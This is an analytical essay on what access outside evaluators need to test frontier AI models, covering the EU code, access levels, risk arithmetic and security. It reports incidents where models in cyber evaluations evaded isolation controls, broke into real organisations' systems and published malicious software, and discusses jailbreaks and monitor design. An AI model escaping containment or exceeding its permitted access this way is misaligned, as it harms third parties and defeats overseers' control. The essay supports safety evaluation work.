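Anthropic's rule covers reviewers of its reasoning, who have 30 days to comment on a report. They may spot a weak argument or an obvious missing test, but they can't discover a hidden capability if nobody ran the experiment that would reveal it. Anthropic has also invited other organisations to evaluate its models, but Version 3.4 says only that Risk Reports will include external evaluations "as appropriate".

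#### What the EU can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code remains voluntary, so a company that gives evaluators one week instead of 20 business days has not automatically broken the law, but it may have to persuade the Commission that its testing was good enough.

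Without enough technical staff, the Commission would have trouble judging whether a company that makes that argument has good reason to withhold gradients or just finds it convenient. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned in 2025 that the Commission needed many more technical staff, and recommended that its AI safety unit grow to 100 people.

### How much access is "adequate"?

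Charnock and colleagues have tried to make the code more precise by defining three access levels for outside evaluators. They link each level to a different one of the code's standards for appropriate methods.

| Level | Access to the model | When it might suit | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including a helpful-only model, the chain of thought and control over the filters | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
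| 2 | Adds grey-box access, including fine-tuning on the evaluator's data and token probabilities | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| 3 | Adds white-box access, including activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative than the state of the art |

Evaluators also receive more information at each higher level. At level 1, they get the system prompt and a list of topics the developer excluded from the training data. At level 3, they get a detailed breakdown of the data and full reports of the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues propose at least 20 business days at levels 1 and 2, and more at level 3.

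Charnock and colleagues derive the minimum partly from another of the code's rules, which requires companies to let outside evaluators study the least protected versions of a model and its chain of thought after release. They argue that providing the same access before release would involve similar costs and security risks, so companies probably have to do that too. This interpretation is reasonable, but they acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

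One weakness of their scheme is that they infer best practice and state of the art largely from what companies have already provided. If every company is reluctant to share internals, white-box access stays in the "more innovative" category and no company has to offer it. If one company showed that it could provide such access safely, it might raise the standard for the rest. Charnock and colleagues think that level 2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, since evaluators could work through an interface without holding the weights.

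The levels also depend mainly on how much more capable or risky the model is, and only indirectly on who might attack it. A small update to a model with a public fine-tuning service could fall under level 1, even though its customers would have grey-box access. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside evaluations, addresses this case more directly by recommending that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can.

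### What companies tell the public about their own tests

Developers can give their own staff any access they like, so their internal tests should be the easiest place to meet the code's minimum. Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* checks the elicitation methods that eight companies reported for their 2025 models against Appendix 3.2.

| Company and model | Elicitation methods reported | Helpful-only model |
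|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extra computing, repeated attempts, tools, scaffolds, prompts revised after failures | Yes, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts, tools, scaffolds, prompting | Yes, though OpenAI did not specify which tests used it |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, tools, scaffolds, prompting | Not listed |
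| Meta, Llama 4 | None | Not listed |
| xAI, Grok-4 | None | Not listed |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None | Not listed |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None | Not listed |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | None | Not listed |

The three companies that reported their methods mostly relied on black-box techniques. Helpful-only models involve extra training, but the institute lists no fine-tuning on dangerous tasks for any of the eight. This leaves a gap between Google DeepMind's theory and the public evidence, because its researchers aim to match a motivated bad actor, who would want the refusals removed.

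The lack of reporting is most worrying for Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, because anyone can download their weights. Matching threat actors' access to these models means giving evaluators white-box access, yet the companies reported none of the methods the institute looked for. They may have run tests without publishing them, but readers cannot tell a careful private evaluation from none. The companies could fix this by disclosing their methods without revealing dangerous details.

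All these models are old by late-2026 standards, so the table is evidence of how companies reported their work in 2025 and may not describe their newest releases.

### What outside evaluators received

Outside evaluators have usually had less time than the EU code suggests and no publicly reported access to the internals of closed models. The next table combines examples collected by Charnock and colleagues with OpenAI's later description of its work on GPT-5.6. A dash means the source gives no details.

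| Evaluator | What it tested | Access or information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | – | One week |
| Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | – | Less than a week |
| METR | An OpenAI model (2025) | Chain of thought, and OpenAI's assurance that its own results did not contradict METR's | – |
| The UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI | OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards (2025) | Several versions of the safeguards, filter scores, design details and known weaknesses | – |
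| The UK institute | GPT-5.6's safeguards (2026) | The monitoring model's reasoning, its labels and the wording of its policies | – |

One week is five business days, a quarter of the period in the code. A team of five working full time gets 25 person-days instead of 100. Evaluators had no more time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the code, than with Claude Sonnet 4, which came out before it.

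In a survey published in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days of access. They also found that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. They treat letting outsiders fine-tune models on their own data as state of the art because companies had allowed it in the past.

More access would not always help a team that has only a week for testing. The team may not even have time to read detailed information about the training data. But some grey-box access can save time. If evaluators can see token probabilities, they can estimate how often a model would give a particular answer without sampling it hundreds of times. A company that cannot delay a release could therefore make a short test more informative, with little effort, by sharing these probabilities.

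In the published examples, government institutes have received much more detail about safeguards than about the models themselves. The reason may be commercial. A company can fix a jailbreak that an outsider finds and then release the product, but the discovery of a dangerous capability may force it to delay the release or add expensive protections. Details of a filter also reveal less about how to build a competing model than activations and gradients do. With this access, outsiders have had a better chance to check whether the safeguards work than to measure how capable the underlying models are.

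### Testing without safeguards has become riskier

The companies' caution about deep access has a stronger basis than it had in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models involved in the Hugging Face incident were undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards to test their full capabilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. eWeek reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations' systems during evaluations.

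An evaluator who removes a model's refusals to get an accurate score may create a danger that the public product does not pose. The same would apply to an outside organisation, and a small non-profit may find it harder than OpenAI to build a secure environment. This is a reason to let outsiders work on the developer's systems through an interface, even if they need white-box methods.

The new precautions also slow testing. In August OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra and other cybersecurity work. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to the new environments, though OpenAI prioritized safety research. It also began monitoring every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators.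 OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the model.

Such monitoring could conflict with the independence of outside tests. Appendix 3.5 of the EU code bars a company from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission. With that data, the company could learn the questions and train later models to pass. If OpenAI applies its new monitoring to outside evaluators, they would have to let the company's systems monitor their tests, or run them somewhere else secure enough to contain the model.

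## How should the access for an evaluation be chosen?

Under company policies and the EU's code, evaluators should match the access that likely attackers would have, but they still have to decide which attackers matter most. The following example uses invented numbers to show how that decision can depend on whether a model's weights leak.

Suppose a company offers a closed model through an API. Malicious users succeed at a harmful task in 1% of attempts with the safeguards on, while people who have the weights and fine-tune them succeed in 40%. API users make 100 attempts a year. If the weights get out, the people who hold them make 50. Let p be the probability that the weights are out in a given year. The expected number of successes a year is then:

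API users: 100 × 0.01 = 1

Holders of escaped weights: 50 × 0.40 × p = 20p

The two risks are equal when p is 5%. API users have five times as many expected successes as holders of the weights if p is 1%, and a quarter as many if p is 20%.

An evaluator who applied the 40% rate to API users would predict 40 successes a year instead of 1, overstating the risk from them fortyfold. If the company published the weights, p would be 1, and the holders' 50 attempts would produce 20 successes. An evaluator who applied the 1% rate to those attempts would predict 0.5 successes, understating the risk fortyfold.

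### What the example leaves out

The example treats every success as equally harmful. If each success by a group that steals weights does ten times as much damage as one by an API user, the two risks are equal at p = 0.5%.

It also ignores whether attempts succeed or fail together. If the 100 API attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 63%. But suppose each year has a 10% chance of a universal jailbreak that lets 10 attempts succeed, and that nothing works in other years. The average is still one success a year, but the company would face ten in the same year. Escaped weights have a similar effect. If p is 5%, there are no successes from this source in most years, but about 20 in one year out of twenty. The risks can differ even when the averages are equal, because a company or government that could cope with one incident might be overwhelmed by 20.

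Nobody can measure p well, and a one-year figure doesn't account for thieves keeping the weights in later years. If the chance of a first theft is 5% at the start of each year, then over three years the expected number of successes is 3 for API users and about 5.8 for holders of stolen weights, because weights stolen in the first year can be used in all three.

A capability evaluation can supply only the two success rates. The number of attempts, the harm from each success and the value of p have to come from other sources, such as records of misuse and assessments of the company's security.

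### One level or several?

Suppose the evaluators also test a helpful-only model with the filters off and no further fine-tuning, and it succeeds in 10% of attempts. They could report one or all of the three success rates.

| Policy | Result | Whom it describes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched access, for API users only | 1% | API users, while the safeguards hold | What happens if the safeguards fail or the weights escape |
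| Deepest access only | 40% | People who can fine-tune the weights | Whether the safeguards work |
| Several levels | 1%, 10% and 40% | Each kind of actor separately | The number of attempts and the value of p |

Only the middle figure shows that a jailbreak could raise API users' successes from 1 a year to about 10. It also helps the company decide what to protect, since the company can keep API users near 1% with better filters but needs better security to stop a thief from reaching 40%.

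Matched access looks much better if evaluators match every relevant attacker, including those who steal the model's weights. But they then also need white-box tests, so in practice they test at several levels of access.

Evaluators with only a week may have to concentrate on one level of access, and can reasonably choose the one where the result could most change their estimate of the total risk. Suppose p is 5%, and that before testing they think the fine-tuned success rate could be between 10% and 60%. Holders of escaped weights would then have between 0.25 and 1.5 expected successes a year. If the success rate through the API could be between 0.1% and 5%, API users would have between 0.1 and 5. The API range is wider, so the evaluators should spend the week on the safeguards. If the company plans to publish the weights, the range for holders becomes 5 to 30, and the evaluators should spend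 the week on fine-tuning instead.

With more time, evaluators can save work by starting at the deepest level of access. If they fine-tune the model freely and it succeeds in only 0.5% of attempts, they may be able to skip the other levels for that harm, as long as their skill and effort at least match the attackers'. If it succeeds in 40%, they need to test the shallower levels to find out which attackers can get that performance.

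### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues want companies to report both "pre-mitigation" results, from a model that does not refuse requests, and "post-mitigation" results, from the protected model that users get. They also want companies to test how easily attackers can get round the protections, including through a fine-tuning service. The pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results can combine in four ways.

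| Dangerous capabilities without safeguards? | Reliable refusals with safeguards? | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Probably safe through an API or with open weights |
| No | No | May be safe to deploy, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| Yes | Yes | May be safe through a restricted API if the company secures the weights |
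| Yes | No | Not safe to deploy in any form without stronger safeguards |

Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

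OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o were about equally capable, with scores of 70–75%, so a capability test alone would not have distinguished them. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with only 10–15%. If a score above 60% is unacceptable, o1 might be safe to offer through an API, while GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards first.

The other two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 55% and 45%, and both complied with 10–15% of the dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues suggest that these models might be safe even with open weights, though they warn readers not to treat their numbers as definitive. Their conclusion is too strong for a multiple-choice test of models that nobody had fine-tuned for the task, because the scores are only lower bounds.

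Companies also need to show that a model tested "without safeguards" really has none. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" although the models kept refusing requests. Evaluators can guard against this error by reporting the refusal rate beside the score from every such test.

#### Objections

One objection is that a company whose model cannot do the dangerous task has no need to show that the model would refuse, because one good argument for safety is enough. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing refusals now shows whether the safeguards are likely to work on a more capable model later. This reply is persuasive if the company will reuse the same safeguards, but less so if it will redesign them.

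Testing at several levels of access costs more than testing at one. Evaluators can reuse the tasks and the grading, but they have to repeat the runs, and fine-tuning needs specialist staff. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can support both capability tests and safeguard tests, so a company could divide the work between organisations. Cost is a good reason to skip the extra levels for a minor update, but a poor one when a company is about to publish the weights of a much more capable model.

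Detailed results can be hazardous too. If a report shows that a model scores far higher without its safeguards, criminals can learn which model to attack, and examples of the model's answers might help them directly. Bowen and colleagues suggest telling the public only whether a model crossed each threshold and giving the methods and full results to government institutes, which would publish summaries.

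This would protect the dangerous details but hide how close the model came to the threshold. A company could publish a rough margin without revealing any of the tasks.

### The security cost of deep access

Deep access makes evaluators a possible route to theft or leaks. The Access–Risk Matrix in the RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues rates this danger for different kinds of access. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access meaningfully helps an attacker, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where the combination does not apply.

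| Evaluator's access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that stays open too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model, including by fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
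| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| The hardware and servers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk and that the ability to change a model is the most dangerous kind. Even an evaluator who can only send prompts could use the answers to distill the model.

The matrix puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row, although an evaluator who studies activations through an interface cannot simply copy the model. A company that relied on the "high" rating for this row might refuse access to activations that it could safely grant.

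The ratings come from expert judgement, not incident counts. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, some from frontier companies. Google supported the project. The ratings cover only closed models, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

#### A leak through a contractor

A case from April 2026 suggests that stolen or misused credentials are a real danger. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at another company to work out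 where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment.

The group could use a restricted model but did not have a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut off their access. Evaluators were also far from the only people with access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a security executive's view that thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. Removing evaluators' access might therefore have reduced the risk only slightly.

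In the worked example, suppose giving outside evaluators a copy of the weights raises p from 5% to 6%. This adds 0.2 expected successes a year. An interface that raises p by only 0.1 percentage points would add 0.02. The test is worth running if the company can use what it learns to prevent more successes than the access adds. The interface still needs protection because remote evaluations are vulnerable to theft and manipulation, as *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) warns.

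Hurel and colleagues recommend controls including secure environments that prevent anyone from exporting the weights, credentials that expire automatically, and security checks on evaluators before they get access. They also want evaluators to request only the access their test requires. For example, a team estimating what someone could do with stolen weights needs to fine-tune the model, but may not need to download it.

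#### Tests that reached real systems

A model can also do harm during the test itself, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents at Irregular, an outside evaluator, which Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

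These models still had their safety training, but Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring it uses to prevent misuse of its public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what happened, and that testing without them is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. Models from OpenAI and Meta also reached outside organisations during tests at Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). When several companies rely on one evaluator, a mistake by that evaluator can affect them all.

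The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related problem when it deliberately imitated attackers in an evaluation. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI gave models internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a human attacker would, and disabled OpenAI's cyber classifiers to measure underlying capability. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. AISI discovered the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

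Giving a model the tools an attacker would have can be dangerous even when the evaluator has no access to the model's internals. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It was able to resume most of its work about two months later, after tightening controls on internet access, introducing real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs evaluations. An evaluator who restricts internet access for safety should say so, because an attacker without that restriction might do better.

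### A procedure

The steps below combine recommendations from several sources with some inferences. The sequence as a whole is also an inference.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Name the actors who could cause the harm, with their skill, money and time | The Frontier Model Forum and the EU code |
| List the access each actor has now, and what they might gain before the company could reverse its decision | OpenAI's policy considers expected access; the time limit is inferred |
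| Test at or above that access, with at least the actor's skill and effort | The EU code and Redwood Research; starting at the deepest level is inferred |
| State which safeguards and security the conclusion depends on | Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions; putting numbers on them is inferred |
| Test again when one of those assumptions changes | OpenAI's policy covers new fine-tuning services and the release of weights; the trigger after a breach is inferred |

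The list of actors should include people who reach the model through an evaluator or a trusted customer, since they may face fewer safeguards than the public. The list should also include a reason for each omission. A company that leaves out thieves is making a claim about its security, and someone should check that claim.

In the worked example, the company might conclude that it expects no more than two successes a year, provided that:

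- the safeguards keep API users' success rate at or below 1%
- it does not sell fine-tuning
- the probability that the weights are out stays at or below 5%

A reader who thinks the probability is really 20% can then work out that the total would be five. The reader could not have made this correction if the company had only called the model safe.

### When to test again

Several kinds of event could undermine these assumptions, and each calls for a different test.

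| Event | What changes | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The company starts to sell fine-tuning | Customers gain grey-box access | Fine-tuning through the actual service, with its checks on |
| The company relaxes safeguards for some customers | Those customers can get closer to the helpful-only result | The version they will receive |
| Someone finds a universal jailbreak | API users' success rate may rise from 1% towards 10% | The safeguards, before and after a fix |
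| The company plans to publish the weights | Anyone will have white-box access | Fine-tuning with every safeguard off |
| An evaluator's or customer's credentials leak | Outsiders may gain privileged access | Whatever version and tools the credentials opened |
| Someone steals the weights | The thief has white-box access permanently | Fine-tuning with the best current methods |

The timing of a test matters as much as what triggers it. A company can delay a fine-tuning service or an open release until the tests are finished, but it cannot control when a theft happens. If it waits for a breach before testing with white-box access, it will spend the first weeks afterwards not knowing how dangerous the stolen model is. If it had tested earlier, it could warn governments and likely targets immediately, then test again to see whether better methods had made the old result out of date. In the worked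 example, confirmation of a theft would raise the expected number of successes from two a year to 21.
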